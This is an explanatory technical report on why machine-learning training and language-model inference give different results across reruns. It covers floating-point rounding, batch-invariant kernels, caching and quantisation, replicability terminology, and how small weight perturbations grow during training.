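# Reproducibility of machine-learning outputs across reruns, and how it relates to stability, generalisation and privacy

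## What can change when a learning procedure is run again

A machine-learning training procedure takes a collection of examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and returns a model, a function that labels new emails. The procedure usually starts from random numbers and works through the examples in random order, and the examples themselves are drawn at random from a much larger population. A second run can therefore produce a different model, and what the difference means depends on what changed between the two runs.

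A company that retrains its fraud detector each month would prefer not to reverse its decisions about customers who have done nothing new. A patient whose record is in a hospital's training set would want the model to be much the same if it were trained without that record. These concerns involve different reruns, and resolving one often doesn't resolve the other.

Some notation keeps them apart. Let D be the distribution behind the data, the source that produces each possible example with some probability. Nobody sees D itself. The procedure receives a sample S, which consists of n independent draws from D. Let r be the seed, the number that fixes the procedure's pseudo-random choices, and let M be the machine, meaning the hardware together with its software libraries. A learner is then a function A, and the model it returns is

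h = A(S; r, M).

*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022), the founding paper of the theory of replicable algorithms, treats an algorithm's output as depending only on the sample and the randomness, since an algorithm on paper has no hardware. On a real computer, hardware is a third input. The review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) lists experiments in which the same seed led to different results on different platforms. It also describes a deterministic program that gave the same result every time on one graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip on which most large models train) and a different but equally repeatable result on another.

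The letter r also covers several sources of randomness. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) include the initial weights, the order of the examples, random alterations to the training data, dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) and the search for good settings such as the learning rate. They observe that many researchers try a few sets of initial weights and consider that enough.

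### Four reruns

| Rerun | Stays the same | Changes | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fixed | S, r, M | nothing | Does the computation repeat exactly? |
| New seed | S, M | r | How much of the model is due to arbitrary choices in training? |
| Fresh data | r, M | all of S, from the same D | Would another sample from this source have led to the same model? |
| One example replaced | r, M and n − 1 examples | one example in S | How much does the model depend on a single record? |

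*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) uses a grid to separate these changes. The grid covers one fixed input x, such as a loan applicant. Each row is a seed, each column is a possible sample, and each cell contains a 1 if the trained model classifies x correctly and a 0 if it does not. Retraining on the same data with a new seed changes the row. Training on fresh data with the same seed changes the column, as does replacing one example, though the new column's sample is then almost identical to the old one. An independent team with its own data and seed changes both the row and the column. If everything is fixed, the second run should land in the same cell. If it gives a different model, the cause lies in the machine, which the grid does not represent.

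Suppose a quarter of the cells for x hold a 0, so that the overall error rate on x is 25% however the zeros are arranged. If the zeros fill a quarter of the columns, some samples are misleading about x, and changing the seed won't help. Cohen and colleagues describe a rare group of people who happen to be missing from the sample. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 100 people has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of containing none of its members. If the zeros instead fill a quarter of the rows, unlucky seeds cause the errors, and retraining on the same data with a new seed gets x right three times in four.

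Bouthillier and colleagues measured how different sources of randomness affect performance on five tasks, including image classification and two language tasks. For each source within training, they trained 200 times, varying only that source, and they did another 200 runs with every seed fixed. They could not draw new data from the distribution D, so they resampled their dataset with replacement. Resampling the data caused the most variation in measured performance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the examples.

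Those networks are now small and old. *LODESTAR* (2026) offers a more recent comparison, from a method that trains a component to steer a frozen language model in question answering. Three training runs reached average F1 scores (a measure of overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 1) of 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390, a standard deviation of 0.0054. The runs differed only in what the paper calls the training-data seed. This seed changed how the questions were grouped and ordered, but the pool of 1,939 questions stayed the same, so these are new-seed reruns, not fresh-data ones. A rerun with the same seed moved the score by 0.0010. That single rerun shows that the score can change even when the seed does not, but it is weak evidence for the roughly five-to-one ratio between the two figures.

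### What counts as the same result

The strictest standard requires the two files of model weights to be identical bit for bit. In *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a committee of the US National Academies considers this a reasonable expectation for most computations. The committee accepts results within an agreed range in some cases, such as when parallel processors add numbers in varying order and produce slightly different answers that are equally credible.

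Two models can also make the same predictions without being bit-for-bit identical. For example, reordering a neural network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the file but not the function it computes. The natural measure of how much two models' predictions differ is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they predict differently. Industry papers call this churn.

Requiring two runs to have similar accuracy is much weaker than requiring them to make similar predictions. Two spam filters that each mislabel 10% of a set of emails would rank equally in a benchmark table, but they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of the emails, depending on how many mistakes they share.

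Finally, one can ask for similar distributions over outputs, which is a property of the procedure and not of any two models. Suppose a procedure ignores its data and returns model A or model B on the toss of a fair coin. Its output distribution is the same for every dataset, yet two runs with independent tosses return different models half the time. If the two runs share the toss, they always agree. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) attributes the strength of replicability to its requiring the same output, whereas several related guarantees, including differential privacy, require only similar distributions.

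Experimental scientists often want a looser standard than any of these. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, separates the outcome of an experiment from its analysis and its interpretation. When classifiers of handwritten digits are compared, the labels are the outcome, the error rates are the analysis, and the conclusion about which classifier is best is the interpretation. Gundersen counts the experiment as reproduced if independent investigators reach the same conclusion, even if the labels and error rates differ. This standard is sensible for scientific claims but poor for decisions about individuals, because a loan applicant's label could change between runs that count as reproducing the same result.

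### Error, and the distance between distributions

The **risk** of a model is its average error over the whole distribution D. A spam filter that mislabels 8% of all the mail the source can produce has risk 0.08.

The **empirical risk** is the average error on a given sample, here the training sample. If the filter mislabels 30 of its 1,000 training emails, its empirical risk is 0.03.

The **generalisation gap** is the difference between the two, in this case 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05.

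Since D is unknown, researchers estimate risk on a test set, a sample that the procedure did not train on, and the estimate varies with the sample drawn. On 1,000 independent test emails, the measured error of a filter with risk 0.08 has a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this binomial formula came close to the variation they saw when they resampled data. Two models with equal risk can therefore easily score a percentage point apart.

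If the sample S is fixed and the seed is random, the learner's output has some distribution P. A different sample S′ gives another distribution, Q. Comparing procedures requires a way to measure the distance between such distributions.

The **total variation distance** between P and Q is the largest value of |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E, where an event is any set of possible outputs. If P gives models A and B probability 0.5 each, and Q gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1.

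The second measure takes ratios into account. P and Q are **(ε, δ)-close** if every event E satisfies

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ  and  Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E) + δ.

For the same two distributions, the smallest ε that works with δ = 0 is ln(0.5/0.4), about 0.22. When ε = 0, the condition is that the total variation distance is at most δ, so the pair is also (0, 0.1)-close.

Probability ratios matter for rare outputs. Suppose S contains a patient's record and S′ does not. The learner leaks the record with probability 0.001 when it trains on S and never when it trains on S′. The total variation distance between P and Q may be only 0.001, but no finite ε bounds the ratio of the leak's probabilities, because the leak is possible under P and impossible under Q. So δ must be at least 0.001. Differential privacy requires (ε, δ)-closeness for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, which limits how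 much one person's record can affect the output distribution.

### Learning to a given accuracy

Theorists usually judge a learner against a **hypothesis class** H, a set of candidate rules. For example, H could contain every rule of the form "flag every transaction above t dollars", one for each threshold t.

In the **realizable** case, some rule in H labels the data perfectly. The learner succeeds at accuracy α, with failure probability β, if its model has risk at most α with probability at least 1 − β over the sample and the seed. The **agnostic** case doesn't assume a perfect rule, because labels may be noisy or H too crude. The model's risk then has to be within α of the lowest that any rule in H can achieve. If the best threshold mislabels 30% of transactions and α is 0.01, a model with risk 0.31 meets this standard.

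The agnostic case requires more data. Under the standard bounds that Cohen and colleagues cite, the number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to 1/α in the realizable case and 1/α² in the agnostic case. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the requirement by roughly 10 in the realizable case and 100 in the agnostic case. Both bounds also grow with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible combination, and is 1 for thresholds.

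Two runs can both succeed in this sense and still return different rules. Suppose transaction amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 dollars, and the true threshold is 500. Every threshold from 490 to 510 then has risk at most 0.01. If one run returns 493 and the next returns 508, both succeed at α = 0.01, but the two rules disagree on 1.5% of transactions.

In the realizable case, two models with risk at most α disagree on at most 2α of inputs, because they can differ on an input only if at least one of them is wrong there. The same argument gives a much weaker bound in the agnostic case. If the best achievable risk is 0.30 and α = 0.01, two successful models can each have risk up to 0.31, so the bound on their disagreement is 62% of inputs.

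### "Reproducible" and "replicable"

*Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the phrase "reproducible research" to a 1992 paper by Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout's group. Claerbout wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild an article's calculations and figures with a single command. In 2006, Peng and co-authors, writing about epidemiology, distinguished this from "replication", in which independent investigators collect new data.

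Then in 2009, a workshop paper by Drummond at a machine-learning conference swapped the meanings of the two terms with little justification, and other writers followed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer science, used the swapped meanings too when it introduced badges in 2016 for articles whose results others had confirmed.

Most other fields used the two terms the opposite way. In 2019 the National Academies defined "reproducibility" as consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions, and "replicability" as consistent results across studies that each obtain their own data. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the society was swapping its two definitions after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization.

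In their 2022 paper, Impagliazzo and colleagues call an algorithm "reproducible" if, with its internal randomness fixed, it usually returns the same output on two different samples from one distribution. In a footnote to the title, they acknowledge that this conflicts with ACM's revised guidance, of which they had regrettably been unaware. All four then joined Bun and colleagues, who renamed the property "replicability" because reproducibility requires the same input data and the two samples differ.

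The fit is imperfect. The National Academies' criterion is "same input data", while ACM asks whether the second team uses the original author's artifacts or develops its own from scratch. A team that runs the author's code and random string on new data falls somewhere in between. The mathematical property is also far narrower than replicability in science generally, where methods may vary and results need only be consistent.

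Researchers still use the new name. A dissertation from the University of California San Diego is titled *Replicable Learning Algorithms*. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (Svendsen, 2026) explains that researchers can reproduce a result when they share code, data and randomness, and that the result is replicable if they could also get it without sharing the data.

Below, "bitwise reproducible" means that the same data, code and seed give identical bits. "Replicable" refers only to the property that Impagliazzo and colleagues defined, even where their paper calls it "reproducible".

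## Why the same data, code and seed can still give different results

A rerun with the same data, code and seed can give a different result because computers round numbers and can add them in a different order from one run to the next. A given chip always returns the same sum for the same two numbers, but the total rounding error in a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

### Rounding and the order of addition

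A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, along with an exponent that sets its size. The numbers that this format can represent are close together near zero and further apart as they grow. Around 100,000,000 they are 8 apart, so the format has no way to write 100,000,001, and the computer rounds 100,000,000 + 1 back down to 100,000,000. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

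(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the total can depend on how the terms are grouped. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. Their exact total is zero, but a program that added them in 10,000 random orders got 102 different totals.

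A neural network's computation consists largely of such sums. Each entry in the product of two matrices can be the sum of thousands of terms, and large models usually round the results to 16-bit formats, which have far fewer digits. One common format, bfloat16, keeps only 8 binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits.

### What changes the order

A GPU divides each calculation among many processors called cores, which run programs called kernels. A kernel can combine the cores' results by atomic addition, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that every result is added, but the cores may finish in a different order each time.

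Thinking Machines Lab explains that language models rarely need atomic additions. The main exception is the backward pass of training, which calculates how each weight should change. FlashAttention, a common implementation of the operation that lets a model draw on earlier words, uses atomic additions there. A widely used variant avoids them by repeating some of the work, which takes 40% more arithmetic.

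Large models also run on several GPUs, which have to add their partial results together. If the GPUs pass a running total around a ring, the order of addition for each input depends on its place in the batch, the group of inputs processed together. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) recommends methods that always add in the same order, though these require more communication on older systems.

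Software libraries add another source of variation, because they often contain several kernels for one operation and choose between them automatically. Nvidia's cuDNN library, for example, can time the candidates and keep the fastest, so a small difference in timing can lead to a different kernel. A new GPU or library version can change the order of addition too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) summarises guidance from the machine-learning library PyTorch that, with the right settings, training can repeat exactly on a given platform and software release, but results from a CPU and a GPU may not match bit for bit.

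Training can magnify differences in the last digit until they substantially change the trained model. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained an image classifier 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of accuracy in the same-seed runs was 74% of that in the different-seed runs. They conclude that GPU effects dominate the other sources of randomness, but their data do not support so strong a claim. The same-seed runs had only 55% of the variance of the different-seed runs, and a standard deviation estimated from 50 runs is uncertain by about 10%.

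Engineers can remove this variation. Hatta describes a system by Chen and co-authors that replays recorded randomness and patches the operations whose results vary. The team used it to reproduce seven deep-learning models exactly, including one commercial model.

### Language models at temperature zero

The same problem appears after training, when the weights no longer change. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and normally picks a token at random according to them. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the token with the highest score instead, the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next.

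Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation in a trained language model's outputs to batching. A server handles many users' requests together for efficiency, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The lab rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, because running a trained language model typically involves no atomic additions, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical bits every time.

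Batch size affects the order of addition because kernels are designed to keep every core busy. Suppose each request requires summing eight terms. With a large batch, each core can take a whole sum and add its terms from first to last. With a small batch, there are fewer sums than cores, so the kernel may have one core add the first four terms and another add the last four, then combine the two parts. The rounding errors differ even though the request hasn't changed.

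Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms were as large as a million. Repeating either calculation gave the same result every time.

A kernel is **batch-invariant** if its result for one request doesn't depend on how many other requests are in the batch. Most kernels aren't, so a server can be deterministic while its users see varying answers. The server would return the same text if exactly the same requests arrived in the same groups, but each user controls only their own request. The other requests are in effect part of the machine M.

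Other requests can affect an output more directly in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. These parts have limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on the other tokens in the batch (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*).

### From a last digit to a different answer

A rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Suppose the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Adding the same numbers in a slightly different order could make "butter" more probable, and the model would then write "butter" instead.

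Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two scores have to be for batching to change the top token. They had a small language model make 32,640 next-token predictions, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the top token 62 times (0.19%), while repeating the unbatched run changed nothing. All 62 changes were among the 4.3% of predictions in which the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, meaning the second token was at least 95% as probable as the first.

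Near-ties also explain the pattern that Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other requests, on three kinds of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei chip. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed between runs, while those in the middle varied noticeably.

The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains why. With only two possible tokens, whose scores are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

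p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

If rounding changes the difference between the scores by a small amount d, then p changes by about p(1 − p)d. When d is 0.01, p changes by about 0.0025 if p is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 if p is 0.99.

Fu and colleagues found similar variation in models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. In their tests, the variation grew as the batch size rose from 2 to 16, whereas Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw almost no change between 2 and 64. The effect of batch size may therefore depend on the model and kernels.

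A small chance of a change at each token adds up over a long answer. If every token had an independent 0.2% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change. The text after that point usually differs as well, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Gond and colleagues observed this when they ran the same requests through an 8-billion-parameter model with and without batching. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no consecutive matching tokens.

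Thinking Machines Lab reported the best-known demonstration in September 2025. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Since that first split separated only 8 outputs from the rest, most of the variety came from later points where the top candidate tokens were nearly tied.

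Both birthplaces are correct, and many such differences are harmless. They matter more when a model acts as an agent, using tools and responding to the results, because a changed token can lead to a different action, which then gives the agent different information. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent that might check an account in one run and pass the case to a human in another. They also note that fixing the seed doesn't prevent a web page or a database record from changing between runs.

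### Ways to make answers repeat

The direct remedy is to rewrite the kernels so that they always add in the same order. This is hardest for attention, where the sum runs over all the earlier tokens and a kernel often has to split it to keep the cores busy. A kernel splitting 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts would normally put 250 in each, but it might use fewer, larger parts when the server is busier. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the part size at 256 tokens, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232 regardless of load.

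With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. To measure the slowdown, the lab generated 1,000 short texts with a smaller model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the standard.

SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, adopted this approach in the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests that repeated the same generation 50 times under various conditions. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced a single output in every test. Gond and colleagues later found that the deterministic mode generated 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second, depending on the workload.

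All requests in a batch pay this price, even if only one user wants a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid that. It generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks it, in four steps:

1. The server drafts a few dozen tokens in the usual way, without showing them to the user.
2. It runs the same model over the draft again in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. This is much faster than writing the text, because the model can process all the drafted tokens at once.
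3. It keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the check, and replaces that token with the one from the check.
4. It discards the rest of the draft and continues from there.

The server also overwrites the intermediate results it stored during drafting with those from the check. Otherwise, rounding differences in the stored values could affect later tokens even when the drafted tokens were right.

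In one test, the server was handling 11 requests, one of which had to be repeatable. It generated 931 tokens per second with no guarantee of repeatability, 415 with SGLang's deterministic mode and 911 with LLM-42. When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. In the worst workload, the server had to regenerate 11% of its tokens.

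Longer drafts make checking more efficient per token but waste more work after a mismatch. In an online test, the share of regenerated tokens rose from 7% with 32-token drafts to 46% with 256-token drafts. LLM-42 therefore keeps drafts short and checks several requests' drafts together. Gond and colleagues evaluated it on only one 8-billion-parameter model, so the efficiency gains could differ for much larger models.

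#### Training for wider margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the top two scores were less than a chosen margin apart:

penalty = max(0, m − gap).

They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the rounding differences, which is nearly the worst case. They doubled it because rounding could lower the leading score by that amount and also raise the runner-up's by the same amount.

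On grade-school maths problems, the penalty reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The share of answers that differed between batched and unbatched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer changes.

This method does not slow generation, but it does not guarantee identical results, because some near-ties remain and the largest rounding differences are as large as before. The improvement also did not extend to programming problems, and all the training experiments used models with fewer than half a billion parameters. For now, the method looks more suited to reducing variation than to replacing exact methods.

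Using more digits is simpler. In another of their tests, the top token changed in 320 of 32,640 predictions with bfloat16, in 45 with a more precise 16-bit format and in none with 32-bit numbers. Zero changes in that many predictions is still compatible with a rate of about one in 11,000, enough to affect some long answers. They estimate that 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and computation.

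Their results also show that a test can miss the problem if it covers too few sequence lengths or batch sizes. With sequences of 512 tokens, the kernels happened to be batch-invariant at every batch size tried. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered more than half of the score gaps, but batches of 32 altered none.

#### Controlling the cache and the number format

Like batching, caching can affect a request's output without the user seeing it. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, most servers reuse the stored results for that text instead of recalculating them. This saves a lot of time for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. However, the server may have calculated the stored results one token at a time, whereas it would recalculate them in large blocks, adding the numbers in a different order.

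*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, so batching can't affect the results. With reuse of earlier calculations turned off, 80 multi-step agent tasks repeated exactly in all ten configurations, down to the probability of every token. With reuse on, a 7-billion-parameter model took a different course in 37.4% of tasks than with reuse off.

The figure rose to 82.5% when the weights were in a 4-bit format. Storing weights in fewer bits, known as quantisation, is a common way to fit a model on a smaller machine. To find out why, the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits, keeping their rounded values, and ran them with the ordinary 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell to 33.4%, so the extra variation came mainly from how the software calculates with 4-bit weights. The test covered only the program llama.cpp, and other software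 may behave differently.

llama.cpp also keeps a second, larger cache of whole conversations, and this turned out to cause most of the differences between repeated runs. When the researchers ran the same series of tasks twice with reuse on, 38.8% of tasks differed. Turning off the second cache reduced this to 1.2% and increased the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds. Recalculating everything took 0.871 seconds.

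The lower-overhead setting works well for repeating a whole series of requests in the same order, but an answer can still depend on what the server did beforehand. In tests that changed the order of 80 tasks, the answers to between 12 and 20 of them matched the fresh calculation in some orders but not in others.

None of this made the model detectably better or worse on average. In 1,300 attempts at maths problems, reuse changed 13 answers from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. A user who asks the same question twice could still get a right answer the first time and a wrong one the second.

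### Is one repeatable answer desirable?

Joshi and colleagues object to the aim of making a model return one fixed answer. A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and the temperature-zero answer is only one of them. Testing only that answer can miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of sampled answers to a question, the temperature-zero answer may look fine every time, while 100 random samples would probably include at least one dangerous answer. Joshi and colleagues would prefer developers to check that the distribution of answers is stable and that the meaning stays acceptable when the wording varies.

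This is a good argument against judging a model by one answer per question, but a weaker one against repeatable arithmetic, because random sampling can be repeatable too. SGLang's deterministic mode derives its random choices from a seed, so a tester can draw 1,000 varied answers with 1,000 seeds and later recreate any of them. Accidental variation from batching is also a poor substitute for sampling, because it affects only near-ties. At temperature zero, an alternative with a 10% chance against 90% for the leading token would almost never appear, however many times the tester repeated the question.

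Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeats are valuable for debugging and for some audits. An engineer who sees an agent delete the wrong file needs to be able to reproduce the failure. If it depended on the state of a cache, replaying the same request may produce a good answer, so the engineer can't tell whether a code change fixed the problem.

Exact reproducibility also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. Because the two programs round numbers differently, the model in effect learns from answers generated by a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, performance collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched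 bit for bit, but it also went smoothly with a standard statistical correction.

Audits often check whether a company is running the model its customers are paying for. If outputs repeated exactly, an auditor could run the same request on the same kind of hardware and check that the output is identical. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for the more usual case, where small differences remain. When the provider and the auditor use the same seed, more than 98% of their tokens match. Where they don't, the auditor measures how far apart the two tokens' scores are. A near-tie suggests a rounding difference, while repeated large gaps suggest a different model or setting. The method could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

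Hatta wants to extend exact checks to training. Nobody can tell how a model was made by reading its billions of weights, but if training were bitwise reproducible, an outsider could run the published code on the published data and confirm that it produces the published model. For the largest models, this would mean paying for the entire training run again.

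## How a tiny difference becomes a different model

Rounding differences are accidental, but most of the randomness in training is deliberate. A network starts from random weights because hidden units with identical weights would receive identical updates and never learn different things. The training procedure shuffles the examples, usually once per epoch (a full pass through the data), and adjusts the weights after each small batch. With images, it often makes random changes such as flips and crops (augmentation) so that the model learns to recognise an object in any position. Dropout stops parts of the network from depending too heavily on one another.

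These choices change the weights far more than a rounding error does, so one might expect them to affect the finished model far more.

### Testing one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested this on a 14-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each source of randomness its own seed. To isolate one source, they trained 100 networks, changing only that source's seed. Rounding differences in Nvidia's cuDNN library can't be seeded, so they turned on its nondeterministic kernels only for that test.

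| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 |
| cuDNN rounding | 0.22 |
| All four | 0.26 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 |

The figures are uncertain by 0.01 or 0.02, so the first four sources are practically indistinguishable. Rounding in a software library produced about as much variation as a new set of initial weights. Pairs of networks also disagreed on nearly the same share of test images no matter which source varied.

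For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed a randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next number the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Their accuracy later became almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the two networks were still different.

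The sources have such similar effects because any change to the weights, even in the last digit, sets off roughly the same divergence.

The divergence requires at least one hidden layer. A linear model has none, and with a suitable learning rate its training always converges to the same minimum of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Changing one bit of a linear model barely changed the course of its training, and no test predictions differed at the end. With one hidden layer added, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.28 points.

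The pattern also held for a small language model and for a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. It was weaker for handwritten digits, where networks reach about 99% accuracy. A one-bit change there produced about three-quarters as much variation in accuracy as all the sources together.

### Nudging one of two identical networks

In an ordinary rerun, random differences keep arriving until training ends, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, reduced the difference to a single nudge:

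1. Initialise a network and train it up to step t.
2. Make an exact copy.
3. Slightly change the weights of the copy.
4. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Compare the finished networks.

Any difference at the end must have grown from the change in step 3. Some nudges imitated one extra training step on a random batch, and others added random noise to the weights.

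Kwok and colleagues call training "stable" if the two networks end up close together. In learning theory, stability usually refers to the effect of replacing a training example, so this report uses the term "sensitivity to perturbation" instead.

#### The loss barrier

Distance between weights is a poor guide to whether two networks have reached different solutions, because very different weights can produce the same predictions. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the **loss barrier**. Let A and B be the weights of the two networks, and L the loss on the training data. Averaging the weights in proportions α and 1 − α gives a new network, αA + (1 − α)B. The barrier is the most by which the loss of such a blend exceeds the same blend of the two original losses:

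barrier = max over α of [ L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B) ],

where α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose A and B each have a loss of 0.13, while the network halfway between them has a loss of 2.30, which is what a classifier gets by giving all ten classes equal probability. The barrier is then at least 2.17. If the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the networks linearly mode connected and usually describe them as lying in the same basin, a low-lying region of the loss.

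Two networks can compute the same function even when there is a high barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Swapping the units doesn't change its output. But averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes both input weights (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the resulting network returns 0 for every x.

#### Sensitivity falls within the first few hundred steps

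In their main experiment, Kwok and colleagues trained a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. At the very start of training, a nudge 0.01% as large as the initial weights produced a high barrier, and so did a change to just one weight. The same nudges had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, which is about step 125 in a run of 25,000 steps, or roughly a third of the way through the first epoch. Halfway through training, only nudges about 10% as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

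Summers and Dinneen had seemed to find the opposite. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the seeds differ, the final accuracy varied almost as much as if the seeds had differed from the start.

The two experiments differ in two ways that could explain this. Summers and Dinneen's networks received different random influences from epoch 50 until the end of training, rather than a single nudge, and were compared by accuracy rather than loss barriers. A 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues, described in *Model Merging* (2026), also trained copies with different noise after they split, but compared them by loss barriers. Early in training, standard image classifiers reached a point after which the copies always ended in the same basin. A network may therefore settle into a basin early while its accuracy still depends on where in the basin it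 ends up.

Two networks that share a basin, with no barrier between them, may still rely on different mechanisms, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally.

#### Re-ordering the neurons

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the nudged copy had learned the same function with its neurons in a different order, as in the |x| example. They used an algorithm that searches for the reordering of one network's neurons that brings its weights closest to the other's. Reordering the neurons this way did not lower the barriers.

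The algorithm doesn't always find the best re-ordering, so a better match might exist. Kwok and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same method does reduce barriers somewhat between networks that started from different random weights. They also found that earlier and larger nudges led to greater differences in the networks' internal representations. On CIFAR-10, averaging the two networks' predictions improved accuracy more when those representations differed more, which would be surprising if the networks were re-ordered versions of each other.

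Networks can also be matched in ways other than re-ordering their neurons, especially transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer's internal vectors can be rotated without changing its output if the surrounding layers are adjusted to match. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed for rotations and several other such transformations, and found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained image transformers and between independently trained versions of the language model GPT-2. So for transformers, a barrier that remains after re-ordering neurons is weaker evidence of a real difference. Theus and colleagues did not test nudged copies, but allowing for more transformations might also remove some of the barriers in Kwok and colleagues' experiment.

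### Why this is not simple chaos

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where a small disturbance in the weather can grow until the forecast is useless. In the simplest model of chaos, the distance between two nearby paths grows exponentially:

d(t) = d(0) · e^(λt), with λ > 0.

Training did not follow this formula in Kwok and colleagues' experiment. Neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially. The formula also implies that a nudge ten times smaller would leave the networks ten times closer at every later step, but the curves for nudges of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable.

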